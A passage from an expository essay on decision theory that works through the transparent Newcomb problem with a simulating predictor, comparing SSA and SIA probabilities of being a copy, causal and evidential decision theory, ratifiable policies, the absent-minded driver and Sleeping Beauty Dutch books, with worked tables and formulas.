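Followers of SSA have to choose a reference class, the set of observers one might have been. Beauty's answer of 1/2 assumes the class includes only her own wakings. Neal shows that if it also includes everyone else's wakings, her answer moves very close to 1/3, because a second waking then roughly doubles her share of all wakings while barely changing the total. The SSA figures below assume the class contains only the agent and her copies, and a wider class would bring them closer to the SIA figures.

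### Counting observers

With either rule, an agent can work out the probability that she is a copy in five steps:

1. Choose a policy for the agent. List the ways the predictor's procedure could go if she follows it, with the probability of each. Call each of these a world.
2. In each world, list everyone who faces the boxes, simulated or real, and note what she sees.
3. Keep only those who see what the agent now sees. If she hasn't looked yet, keep them all.
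4. Give each remaining observer a weight. Under SIA, her weight is the probability of her world. Under SSA, it is that probability divided by the number of observers in her world, including any who dropped out at step 3.
5. Add up the weights of the simulated observers and divide by the total weight of everyone who remains.

In symbols, let P(w) be the probability of world w, n(w) the number of observers in it, m(w) the number who see what the agent sees, and s(w) the number of those who are simulated. Her probability of being a copy is then

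SIA: Σ P(w) × s(w) / Σ P(w) × m(w)

SSA: Σ [P(w) × s(w) / n(w)] / Σ [P(w) × m(w) / n(w)]

Cooper and colleagues, who call SIA "generalised thirding", give an equivalent definition, in which the probability of being in a position is the expected number of times an agent occupies it, divided by the total of these expected numbers across all positions. They write the expected numbers as depending on the agent's policy, so the probability can depend on it too.

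If a perfect predictor tests a one-boxer only on the full box, there is one world with two observers, the copy and the real agent, and both see the million. The probability that she is the copy is 1/2 under both rules, before and after she looks.

If the predictor tests both scenes, there are three observers. One copy sees a full box, another sees an empty one, and the real agent sees a full one. Before she looks, the probability that she is a copy is 2/3. If she then sees a full box, she can rule out being the copy with the empty box, and the probability falls to 1/2. If she sees an empty box, she must be a copy, because the predictor always fills the real box for a one-boxer.

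The "1.5" scheme, in which the predictor runs a second simulation only if the first gives no consistent prediction, is more complicated because the number of observers varies. If the predictor is equally likely to start with either scene, a one-boxer has two worlds to consider:

| Scene tested first | Probability | Simulated observers | Real agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1/2 | One, who sees a full box | Sees a full box |
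| Empty | 1/2 | Two, one who sees an empty box and one who sees a full box | Sees a full box |

On average, there are 1.5 copies among 2.5 observers, so before she looks, the probability of being a copy is 3/5 under SIA. Under SSA, she averages the proportion of copies in each of the two worlds, 1/2 and 2/3, which gives 7/12.

After she sees the million, SSA and SIA again give the same probability that she is the copy. It is 1/2 however likely each world is, because exactly one copy and one real agent see a full box in each world. The two rules still give different probabilities that the predictor tested the full box first, 3/5 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

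None of this applies if the predictor tests only how the copy responds to an empty box. The copy then never sees a million dollars, so anyone who sees it knows she is real.

### How the agent's own policy matters

A two-boxer who sees the same full box can reach a different answer. Suppose again that a perfect predictor simulates only the case where Box B is full. Her copy sees the million and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the real Box B empty. If she is sure that she will take both boxes and she sees the million, she must be the copy.

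For a predictor that runs one simulation of the full box, a single formula covers every policy. Let q be the probability that the real agent finds Box B full, given how she would act. The copy always sees a full box and the real agent sees one with probability q, so the probability of being the copy on seeing it is

1 / (1 + q)

Each world has two observers, so SSA and SIA agree. With a perfect predictor, q is 1 for a one-boxer and 0 for a two-boxer, so the probability of being the simulation is 1/2 for the one-boxer and 1 for the two-boxer. Someone who will toss a coin on seeing the million has a q of 1/2 and should put that probability at 2/3. If Neal's careless assistant makes the predictor wrong one time in a hundred, a one-boxer who sees a full box has about a 50.3% chance of being the simulation, and a two-boxer who sees one has about a 99% chance.

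This also explains a figure in Dawn Drescher's post. For a predictor that tests both scenes, she puts the probability of being in a simulation at 2/3, although a known one-boxer who sees the million should put it at 1/2. Her figure is for an agent who has no inclination toward either choice, or is not aware of one. Suppose this agent thinks she is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer. If she sees a full box, she could be the one-boxer's copy, the real one-boxer, or the two-boxer's copy. Two of these three are simulated, so 2/3 is correct even after she has looked.

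For the "1.5" scheme, Dawn Drescher lists five positions in which an agent could be looking at a full box, three simulated and two real. One of the simulated positions belongs to a two-boxer's copy, which sees the million if the predictor starts with that scene. The other four positions belong to the one-boxer in the table above. Adding up the weights gives a probability of being simulated of 3/5 under SIA and 7/12 under SSA, the same as before looking. If an agent is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer, then under this scheme, or one that tests both scenes, a full box is just as likely in a simulation as in reality, so seeing one doesn't change her probability of being simulated.

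For a perfect predictor, the probabilities of being a copy are:

| What the predictor tests | Before looking | One-boxer who sees a full box | Two-boxer who sees a full box | Unsure which, sees a full box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full box only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Empty box only | 1/2 | 0 | Never happens | 0 |
| Both | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| "1.5", under SSA | 7/12 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/12 |
| "1.5", under SIA | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 |

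The 2/3 figure for a predictor that tests both scenes comes from Dawn Drescher, as do the positions behind the last column for the "1.5" scheme. The other figures are new calculations based on the five steps and her descriptions of the schemes.

A known inclination complicates the calculation. An agent who is strongly inclined to one-box and sees an empty box should suspect even more strongly that she is in a simulation. If she sees the full box she expected, she may become more confident that she is real, which could make two-boxing attractive again and so undermine her original inclination. The probability that she is in a simulation therefore depends on what she will do, which may itself depend on that probability. Cooper and colleagues handle this circularity by looking for policies that still seem best given the probabilities that go with them.

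### A predictor that simulates only on tails

So far, the choice between SSA and SIA has made no difference for a one-boxer who has seen the million. It makes a difference if the predictor sometimes predicts without running a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills Box B with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the copy takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the box full with probability 1/4 + 1/2, or 75%, and a two-boxer finds it full with probability 25%.

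Cooper and colleagues use the ordinary problem, in which Box B is opaque. The situation is then like Sleeping Beauty's, with one observer on heads and two on tails. Under SSA, tails has probability 1/2, and given tails the agent has a 1/2 chance of being the simulated copy, so the probability of being the copy is 1/4. Under SIA, the three possible positions are equally likely, so the probability is 1/3.

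Now make the box transparent, and suppose that on tails the predictor shows the copy a full box, as under the standard rule. For a one-boxer, there are three worlds:

| World | Probability | Who sees a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, box filled | 1/4 | The real agent |
| Heads, box left empty | 1/4 | Nobody |
| Tails | 1/2 | The copy and the real agent |

She sees a full box, so she rules out the second world. Under SSA, the first world has a weight of 1/4, and the tails world has 1/2, which the copy and the real agent share equally. The copy has 1/4 out of a total of 3/4, so her probability of being the copy is 1/3. Under SIA, the copy and the real agent in the tails world each have a weight of 1/2, and the real agent in the first world has 1/4. The copy has 1/2 out of a total of 5/4, so her probability of being the copy is 2/5.

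For a two-boxer who sees a full box, the probability of being the simulation is 1/2 under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and 2/3 under the self-indication assumption (SIA). Both probabilities are higher than in the opaque problem because the simulation is certain to see a full box and the real agent isn't.

The predictor's method matters more here than the choice between SSA and SIA. Suppose that another predictor always simulates the agent with a full box, but a careless assistant does the opposite of what it asks one time in four. This predictor is also right 75% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so nobody could tell it from the first one by its record. But now q is 3/4 for a one-boxer and 1/4 for a two-boxer, and there are two observers whatever happens. These are the probabilities of being the copy for the two predictors:

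| Predictor and rule | Opaque box | One-boxer who sees a full box | Two-boxer who sees a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates only on tails, SSA | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Simulates only on tails, SIA | 1/3 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Always simulates, careless assistant, either rule | 1/2 | 4/7 | 4/5 |

Only the 1/4 and the 1/3 in the opaque column come from Cooper and colleagues. The rest are new calculations.

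Cooper and colleagues also point out that if some number of simulations can account for a prediction, so can a larger number, because the predictor can ignore the extra ones. A perfect predictor might show a full box to ten copies and use only the first one's choice. The other nine copies would not improve its predictions, but they would raise the probability that a one-boxer who sees the million is a copy from 1/2 to 10/11.

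An agent who doesn't know the predictor's method can add a set of worlds for each possible method at step 1. If she is a one-boxer and thinks the predictor is equally likely to make one copy or ten, her probability of being a copy on seeing the million is about 70% under SSA. It is about 85% under SIA, which gives more weight to the method that creates more copies.

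## Causal decision theory with that probability included

A causalist who might be the predictor's copy has to weigh a gain of $1,000 against the chance of causing a very large loss.

### The main case

Suppose a perfect predictor follows the standard rule, so it simulates one copy of the agent looking at a full Box B. The agent expects to take one box if she sees the million and both if she sees an empty Box B. She now sees the million. The amounts below are what the real agent takes home:

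| | If she one-boxes | If she two-boxes | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is the copy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| She is real | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |

If the copy one-boxes, the predictor fills the real Box B, and the real agent takes the million. If the copy two-boxes, the predictor leaves it empty, and the real agent takes the thousand from Box A. Let c be the probability that she is the copy. The expected advantage of one-boxing is then

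c(M − K) − (1 − c)K = cM − K

For a one-boxer or a conformist who sees a full box, c is 1/2, so one-boxing's expected payoff is $499,000 higher than two-boxing's. One-boxing stays ahead as long as c is above 1/1,000. The lowest nonzero value of c for such an agent was 1/3, under SSA with the 75% predictor that simulates only on tails, and one-boxing is ahead by about $332,000 in that case.

Cooper and colleagues get a slightly higher figure, $499,500, for the opaque problem. There, the real agent can't see that the copy's two-boxing has left Box B empty, so she still takes only Box B and gets nothing. With transparent boxes, she sees that it is empty and takes the $1,000.

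The expression cM − K has the same form as tM − K, the value a causalist assigns to an early commitment when she isn't sure whether the predictor has gathered its evidence. In both cases she doesn't know whether she is too late to affect the prediction.

None of this requires an act to influence the past. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* lists the events in order: the predictor scans the agent and runs the copy, the copy chooses, the predictor makes its prediction, and the real agent then faces the boxes. Only the copy's choice affects the prediction. One commenter objected that CDT rules out choices that affect earlier predictions. Neal replied that people often have to act without knowing whether somebody else has already decided, and that this is no problem for CDT. For example, someone might mail a late reference for a friend without knowing whether the hiring committee has already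 met, which would make the letter useless.

Cooper and colleagues contrast this with functional decision theory, in which a single decision influences both the act and the prediction. In causal decision theory, the agent influences the act if she is the real agent and the prediction if she is the simulated copy.

The calculation assumes that the copy wants the real agent to be rich. The post's author admits this assumption may be weak, since a copy who cared only about her own simulated dollars would have no reason to leave the simulated thousand behind.

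### Ratifiable policies

The $999,000 in the table depends on what the real agent will do after the copy has acted. If the real agent would take both boxes whatever she saw, the copy's one-boxing would raise her payoff from $1,000 to $1,001,000, a gain of $1,000,000. The probability of being the copy also depends on the agent's policy. She therefore can't evaluate an act without some view of how she would act in the other situations she might be in. The natural test of a policy is whether it still looks good to someone who expects to follow it.

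Let π be a policy, which may include randomising, and let o be what the agent sees. Let s range over the positions in which she would see it, such as being the copy or being real. The value of an act a under CDT is

V(a | o, π) = Σ P(s | o, π) × U(s, a, π)

Here U(s, a, π) is the expected payoff if she takes act a in position s and she and her copies follow π everywhere else. The policy is ratifiable if, for every o she has some chance of seeing under π, each act she might choose under π has the highest value of V, possibly tied with other acts. What π prescribes for any other o doesn't matter.

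In the main case, let p be the probability that she one-boxes on seeing a full box. She takes both on seeing an empty one, since only the real agent can see that. The probability of being the copy is 1/(1 + p), as before. If she is the copy, one-boxing gains the real agent M − pK, because a full box is worth M + (1 − p)K to her and an empty one is worth K. If she is real, one-boxing costs her K. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

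(M − 2pK) / (1 + p)

| Chance p that she one-boxes on a full box | Probability of being the copy | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | $666,000 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $499,000 |

One-boxing is better at every value of p, so every ratifiable policy has her one-box on a full box. In the first row, a committed two-boxer who sees the million must be the copy, so she has nothing to gain from the extra thousand and a million to lose.

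The one-boxer and the conformist are both ratifiable here, and both get M. They differ only in how they respond to an empty box, which neither ever sees.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists had studied this kind of problem without predictors. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

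If he can't randomise, his best plan is never to exit, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems worth 2, so he wants to abandon his plan, even though he has learned only what he expected to learn.

He does better by randomising. His best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an average payoff of 4/3. When he reaches an exit, the SIA probability that it is the first is 3/5. If he assumes that any change he makes now will also apply at the other exit, he still wants to change the plan. The only plan he would keep on that assumption is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the start.

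If he instead takes his behaviour at the other exit as given, he has no reason to depart from the best plan. Exiting is worth 4 × 2/5, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 2 × 3/5 + 1 × 2/5, which is also 1.6. CDT requires this second way of reasoning. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways appealing and neither universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations do differ between planning and acting but that there is no paradox or inconsistency.

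The transparent Newcomb problem under the standard rule has the same structure as the driver's problem. The copy chooses first and the real agent second, and neither can tell which she is. If the copy takes both boxes, like a driver turning off too early, the payoff is K. If the copy takes one box and the real agent takes both, the payoff is M + K. If both take one box, it is M. The agent would like to take one box as the copy and both as the real agent, but she can't plan to act differently in the two positions.

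In the usual problem, her best policy doesn't involve randomising, but only because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the prize in Box B were $1,500, her best policy would be to one-box on a full box with probability 3/4, for an average of $1,562.50. Under that policy she is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing when she sees a full box, just as the driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing.

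### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this agreement is general. Suppose the agent's policy makes a difference only through exact copies, who see what she might see and randomise independently. Then every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with SIA.

The proof considers a very small change in the policy:

1. Take a policy that sometimes chooses act b on seeing o. Shift a tiny amount of probability, ε, from b to some other act a.
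2. The shift applies wherever she or a copy sees o. But the chance that it changes what happens in two positions at once is of the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough.
3. The change in the expected payoff is therefore ε times a sum over positions. Each position contributes the expected number of times she occupies it, multiplied by the gain from doing a there instead of b while everyone else follows the old policy.
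4. Dividing those expected numbers by their total gives the SIA probabilities. The sum is thus the expected number of times that anyone sees o, multiplied by V(a | o, π) − V(b | o, π).
5. If a had a higher value than b under CDT, the shift would raise the expected payoff, and the policy couldn't have been the best one.

The main case provides a check. If she one-boxes on a full box with probability p, her copy does so with the same probability, and the expected payoff is

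p[M + (1 − p)K] + (1 − p)K = pM + (1 − p²)K

The payoff's derivative is M − 2pK, which is the advantage of one-boxing under CDT multiplied by 1 + p, the expected number of times someone sees a full box. At p = 1, for example, the derivative is $998,000, twice the $499,000 in the table. The derivative is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the payoff rises with p, from $1,000 at p = 0 to $1,000,000 at p = 1.

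SIA is essential to step 4. In the earlier case, the predictor fills Box B at random on heads and simulates the agent with a full box on tails. If the prize is only $2,700, the best policy is always to one-box on seeing a full box. Under SIA, a one-boxer who sees a full box assigns probability 2/5 to being the copy, so one-boxing beats two-boxing by an expected 2/5 × $2,700 − $1,000, or $80. Under SSA the probability is 1/3, and one-boxing is worse by $100. A causalist who follows SSA would therefore abandon the best policy. With a prize of $1 million, the difference between the rules is far too small to affect the decision.

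In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer reaches a related result for Sleeping Beauty problems in which the winnings from each waking are added together. In these problems, a causalist who is a thirder always gets the highest expected payoff, as calculated before the experiment begins, whereas a causalist who is a halfer sometimes doesn't.

Cooper and colleagues restate a sharper version of the theorem from a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer: a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift in its probabilities produces a first-order gain. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves this for agents who may see several different things, as they do when the predictor simulates both scenes. An agent that may randomise always has a best policy, and therefore a ratifiable one. *Imperfect-Recall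 Games* (2024) shows that such policies also exist in games with several players.

### Ratifiable policies that do badly

The theorem guarantees that the best policy is ratifiable, but worse policies can be ratifiable too. In some versions of the transparent problem, a causalist can follow one of these and end up with $1,000.

Suppose the predictor shows one copy a full box and another an empty one, and fills the real Box B only if both take one box. This is the scheme with an empty default. Consider an agent who is sure that she always takes both boxes:

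- If she sees a full box, she must be a copy. One-boxing would change nothing, because the other copy will take both boxes and the predictor will leave Box B empty anyway.
- If she sees an empty box, she is equally likely to be a copy or to be real. If she is a copy, one-boxing again changes nothing, because the other copy will take both. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore behind by $500.

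She has no reason to change either choice, so always two-boxing is ratifiable, and she gets $1,000. Always one-boxing is also ratifiable and gets her M. Switching from the first policy to the second requires two changes, and under CDT she considers them one at a time.

Piccione and Rubinstein give a simpler example of the same trap. Someone goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses left or right again. Going right both times is best, but going left both times is also stable, because changing either choice alone doesn't help.

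The bad policy is less secure than it looks, because a two-boxer who sees a full box is indifferent and could start to one-box there without losing anything. If the chance that she does so exceeds about one in a thousand, one-boxing on an empty box also becomes the better choice, because a copy who does it may complete the pair of one-boxing choices. At a chance of 1%, one-boxing on an empty box is better by about $4,500. But the indifference disappears if the predictor is fallible. Suppose a careless assistant does the opposite of what the predictor asks one time in a hundred. A two-boxer who sees a full box then has about a 1% chance of being real, so one-boxing costs her about $10 on average, and she strictly prefers to take both boxes whatever she sees.

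Tewolde and colleagues point out that one can search for ratifiable policies by repeatedly making small changes that raise the expected payoff. The result depends on the starting policy. With a perfect predictor and an empty default, an agent who starts with a 50% chance of one-boxing in each scene will end up always one-boxing. If she starts with a chance of one in ten thousand, she will stop one-boxing on an empty box and end up with $1,000. They also show that determining whether any ratifiable policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every problem.

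There are only four simple policies, so the agent can compare them directly. If she is confident that her copies will make the same comparison and choose the best ratifiable policy, she will one-box. Under CDT, she chooses the best response to whatever she expects the copies to do, but CDT gives her no grounds for that confidence.

The problem is especially clear in a variant of the absent-minded driver where the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2. The driver should obviously keep going. Yet if he expects to exit whenever he can, he infers that he is at the first exit. Continuing would only bring him to the second, where he expects to exit and get 0, so he exits at the first and gets 1.

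Let x be his probability of continuing. His expected payoff is 1 − x + 2x², with derivative 4x − 1. The derivative is zero at x = 1/4, so continuing with that probability is also ratifiable. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 0.8 under SIA, so he has no reason to prefer either. This policy yields 7/8, the lowest expected payoff of any policy.

A defender of CDT can correctly say that the driver is right to exit if he really will exit next time. But his belief that he will is hard to justify, because he knows the payoffs, has the same reasons at both exits, and could reach the best outcome by never turning the wheel.

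### What the causalist does under each scheme

With a full default, the predictor in the two-copy problem now leaves Box B empty only if both copies take both boxes. The rebel takes both boxes if she sees that Box B is full and only Box B if she sees that it is empty. If she sees a full box, she is equally likely to be a copy or to be real. One-boxing would cost her $1,000 if she is real and make no difference if she is a copy, because the other copy's choice is enough to get the box filled. If she sees an empty box, she must be a copy. Taking both boxes would then make the predictor leave the real Box B empty, and the real agent would get nothing instead of $1,001,000. The rebel's policy is therefore ratifiable, and it is the best one available.

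The same method gives these results for the other schemes when the predictor is perfect. In the "1.5" schemes, the predictor is equally likely to begin with either scene. The results are new calculations and cover only the four named policies.

| What the predictor tests | Ratifiable policies | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Full box only | One-boxer, conformist | M for each |
| Empty box only | Rebel | M + K |
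| Both, default empty | One-boxer, two-boxer | M, K |
| Both, default full | Rebel, conformist | M + K, M |
| "1.5", default empty | One-boxer | M |
| "1.5", default full | Rebel | M + K |

In three of the six rows, a causalist who sees the real million may take both boxes, and she ends up richer for doing so. In those rows, one-boxing isn't ratifiable. With a full default, for example, a one-boxer who sees a full box knows that her act won't affect the prediction even if she is a copy, so she has no reason to leave the thousand.

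Dawn Drescher thought that indexical uncertainty would lead followers of both EDT and CDT to one-box, and that it seemed to do so "unambiguously", unlike precommitment. For CDT, this is right under the standard rule. It is also nearly right about payoffs, since a causalist gets at least M in every row but one. But "unambiguously" is too strong. With an empty default, whether a causalist gets a million dollars or a thousand depends on what she expects her copies to do, and under some of the other schemes she gets at least M without one-boxing on a full box.

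Dawn Drescher mainly doubted whether agents following these theories would realise that they make the same choice at every stage. She suspected that the argument might work even if they didn't. In the main case it does, because one copy's act is enough to fill the box. It fails when the predictor needs two copies to agree, because a causalist who deviates doesn't assume that the other copy will do the same.

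Not knowing the predictor's scheme helps the agent. Suppose a two-boxer thinks the predictor probably tests both scenes with an empty default, but sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it tests only the full box. If the predictor is perfect and she sees a full box, she must be a copy, so she loses nothing by one-boxing. One-boxing also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining a million dollars, an expected gain of $1,000, so always two-boxing is no longer ratifiable. If the careless assistant errs one time in a hundred, a chance of about one in 98,000 that the predictor tests only the full box is still enough. Always two-boxing is therefore a problem mainly for an agent who is almost certain how the predictor works.

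### When the copy can commit too

The two-boxer under the empty default could also use a commitment. A causalist who was sure she was real refused the escrow once the predictor had gathered its evidence. Suppose the predictor also simulates the offer. It runs one copy through the first stage, lets her decide whether to deposit the $1,001, and then shows her a full box in one continuation and an empty box in another. Without a deposit, she would take both boxes in both continuations.

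At the moment of the offer, she is equally likely to be the copy or to be real. If she is the copy and makes the deposit, she will one-box in both continuations, and the predictor will fill the real Box B. This gains the real agent a million dollars whether or not the real agent makes the deposit. If she has made it, she gets M instead of nothing, and if she hasn't, she gets M + K instead of K. If the agent deciding now is real, the deposit costs her the thousand. The expected advantage of the deposit is

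1/2 × M − 1/2 × K

or $499,500. The causalist makes the deposit even though, if she is real, the predictor has already settled what is in Box B.

The deposit helps her because it changes what she does in both scenes, which no single choice in front of the boxes can do. If the predictor instead ran a separate copy through the offer for each scene, one copy's deposit would affect only one of the two choices. Box B would stay empty unless the other copy also made the deposit, and declining would be ratifiable again.

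With a single simulated offer, the causalist would also pay to be bound to one-boxing. Suppose a notary charges a nonrefundable fee f to bind her, and only the real agent's money counts. Her expected advantage from paying is 1/2 × M − 1/2 × (K + f), so she would pay up to $999,000. An evidentialist who is sure that she is real and hasn't yet looked has the same limit. If the causalist already expects to one-box without being bound, as she does under the standard rule, she won't pay because the commitment gains her nothing.

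## Evidential decision theory with that probability included

A causalist who sees a full Box B uses the same probability of being the copy to evaluate both acts, but an evidentialist uses a different probability for each, because her choice is evidence about whether she is the copy. In the main case, this doubles the advantage of one-boxing.

### The main case

Suppose again that a perfect predictor shows one copy a full Box B and fills the real Box B if the copy takes only Box B. The agent sees a million dollars, wants the real agent to be rich, and would take both boxes if she saw an empty Box B.

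If she one-boxes, then everyone who sees a full box one-boxes. She may be the copy or the real agent, but the real agent gets M either way. If she two-boxes, then the copy two-boxes and the predictor leaves the real box empty, so only the copy ever sees a full box. By two-boxing, she would therefore learn that she is the copy and that the real agent will get K. One-boxing is better by M − K, or $999,000.

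For the causalist who expected to one-box, one-boxing had an advantage of only $499,000. The advantage is larger for the evidentialist because she gives no weight to the case in which the real agent sees a million dollars and takes both boxes, which never happens with this predictor.

More generally, let d be the probability that she is the copy, given that she two-boxes on a full box. If one-boxing is sure to get the real agent M, its advantage under EDT is

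dM − K

This has the same form as the causalist's cM − K, but c is the probability of being the copy given what she expects to do. If the predictor simulates only on tails, d is 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA, so the advantage is $499,000 under SSA and about $665,700 under SIA.

If she is certain that she is real, d is zero and she two-boxes to gain $1,000, as in the usual analysis. She one-boxes instead if d is above one in a thousand. Dawn Drescher meant this when she wrote that even a small probability of being simulated would be enough.

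If the agent is unsure whether it is real or a simulated copy, EDT can also assign a value to two-boxing when the box is full, even if the predictor is perfect, because a copy can two-box there without making the predictor wrong.

About half of the evidentialist's $999,000 advantage for one-boxing is again open to the charge of managing the news, since she avoids two-boxing partly because it would show that she is a simulation. The shift in her probability of being the copy, from 1/2 to 1, accounts for $500,000. The remaining $499,000 is the causalist's advantage, which doesn't depend on news. So if the tickle defence is right and she knows her inclination too well to learn anything from her act, she still one-boxes.

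### Choosing alike at every stage

Dawn Drescher questions whether an agent would realise that she makes the same choice at every stage. In the main case, this doesn't matter for the evidentialist either. If she saw no connection between the copy's choice and the real agent's, she would calculate as the causalist does and still one-box.

Suppose instead that the predictor shows ten copies a full box and fills the real one only if all ten take one box. A causalist who expects the others to two-box has no reason to one-box, because her choice alone can't get the real box filled. For an evidentialist who knows that the copies choose alike, one-boxing is evidence that all ten one-box, so it is again better by $999,000. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a CDT agent as deciding only for her present decision point, and an EDT agent as deciding for every point at which she has the same information.

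The assumption that exact copies choose alike is fairly safe. They have the same evidence, want the same thing and reason in the same way, so only chance could make them differ. It is less clear what a choice made on seeing a full box shows about a choice made on seeing an empty one.

### Full boxes and empty boxes

This matters when the predictor tests both scenes and fills the real Box B only if both copies take one box. Suppose first that an agent expects to take both boxes whatever she sees, and that her choice in one scene tells her nothing about her choice in the other. If she sees a full box, her act makes no difference, just as it made none for the causalist who expected to two-box. If she sees an empty box, one-boxing means the real agent, who also sees an empty box, leaves with nothing instead of K. She therefore has no reason to change either choice and ends up with $1,000.

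Suppose that one-boxing in either scene is conclusive evidence that she would one-box in the other, and likewise for two-boxing. If she one-boxes, she can then conclude that both copies one-box, so one-boxing is worth M, while two-boxing is worth K. She therefore one-boxes whatever she sees and gets the million.

Intermediate cases depend mainly on r, the probability that she would one-box on a full box given that she one-boxes on an empty one. When she sees an empty box, one-boxing is worth rM and two-boxing is worth K, so she one-boxes if r is above one in a thousand. When she sees a full box, she one-boxes if there is any chance that she would also one-box on an empty one.

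It is reasonable to think r is high, because someone who leaves the thousand behind when Box B is empty would probably also leave it behind when she could see the million, unless she is a rebel. One-boxing on a full box is weaker evidence of one-boxing on an empty one, because conformists one-box only when the box is full. An agent can be almost sure that she will two-box in both scenes and still have a high r, since r is conditional on an act she doesn't expect to perform. This gives the evidentialist, but not the causalist, a way to escape the bad policy.

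Treating the two choices as linked can also cost an evidentialist $1,000. If the predictor tests both scenes and fills Box B by default, the rebel gets M + K. An evidentialist who is sure that she would act the same way in both scenes compares only the one-boxer's M with the two-boxer's K, so she one-boxes and gets M.

### Counting the copies twice

With a million dollars at stake, the choice between SSA and SIA doesn't change what the evidentialist does in the main case. It matters more in smaller bets, such as one on Sleeping Beauty's coin. Each time Beauty wakes, she may accept a bet that wins her x if the coin landed tails and loses her y if it landed heads. She will wake twice after tails, so on Sunday a plan to accept every time is worth half of 2x minus half of y. It is a good plan as long as y is below 2x. When she wakes, the largest loss she will risk depends on both her decision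 theory and her probabilities:

| | Probability of tails | Limit under EDT | Limit under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA (thirder) | 2/3 | 4x | 2x |
| Halfer rule | 1/2 | 2x | x |

An evidentialist who follows SIA counts the second waking twice. She considers tails twice as likely as heads, and she doubles her winnings after tails because accepting now is evidence that she also accepts on the other day. She therefore accepts if (2/3) × 2x exceeds (1/3) × y, which means she accepts any y below 4x. An evidential halfer counts the second waking only in her winnings, and a causal thirder counts it only in her probabilities, so both get the correct limit of 2x.

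In an example from Conitzer, going left pays $5 after heads, and going right pays $2 at each waking after tails. On Sunday, always going left is worth $2.50 and always going right is worth $2. But when an evidential thirder wakes, she values going left at $1.67 and going right at $2.67, so she goes right.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs used this double counting to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes it with a small sweetener added to each bet. With a 10-cent sweetener, Beauty wins $15.20 on the Sunday bet after heads and loses $14.90 after tails. On the bet at each waking, she loses $19.90 after heads and wins $5.10 after tails. An evidential thirder accepts both and loses $4.70 however the coin lands.

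Causal halfers have a similar problem. In a Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock, Beauty bets $15 on tails on Sunday and $10 on heads at each waking, and she loses $5 in either case. An evidential halfer refuses the second bet because she would lose it twice after tails. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains how Briggs went on to prove that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from Dutch books. Let P(w) be the halfer's probability of a world w, N(w) the number of wakings in it, and X(w) what one bet pays there. Both kinds of agent accept a bet when

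Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

The factor N(w) comes from the evidential halfer's payoffs and from the causal thirder's probabilities.

Defenders of halfing have used this result. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) answers Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

### Which halfer rule

Halfers disagree about what probability Beauty should give to heads after she learns that it is Monday. In David Lewis's version, her probability of heads rises to 2/3. SSA gives the same answer if her reference class contains all of her wakings. "Double halfers" stay at 1/2. They drop the worlds in which nobody has their present evidence and keep the relative probabilities of the rest.

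Double halfing suits EDT better. Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book that works against Lewis's version under either decision theory but not against double halfing. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) also argues against Lewis's version, using only principles its supporters accept. In this argument, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 while she is dreaming, then lowers it when she wakes and learns that the experimenters have woken her today.

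The difference can matter in the transparent problem if the prize is small. Suppose the predictor simulates only on tails, Box B contains $1,800 instead of a million, and the agent can't randomise. She sees a full box. One-boxing is worth $1,800. Under SSA, two-boxing seems to be worth $1,900, so she takes both boxes. Under double halfing, two-boxing is worth $1,600, so she takes only Box B. Before the coin toss, a policy of one-boxing on a full box is worth $1,600 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $1,450, so double halfing leads to the better choice.

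### Why double halfing works

Briggs's proof assumes that the agent always has the same information when she chooses. In a forum comment, Caspar Oesterheld extended the result to agents who may see different things. The argument holds fixed what the agent does on every other observation and asks which act she should choose on seeing o:

1. Under double halfing, each world in which somebody sees o keeps its ordinary probability, divided by the overall probability that somebody sees o. The observers who see o share it equally.
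2. Under EDT, all of them perform the same act, so each of them expects the same payoff in that world. Adding up their shares gives the world's whole probability multiplied by that payoff, however many of them there are.
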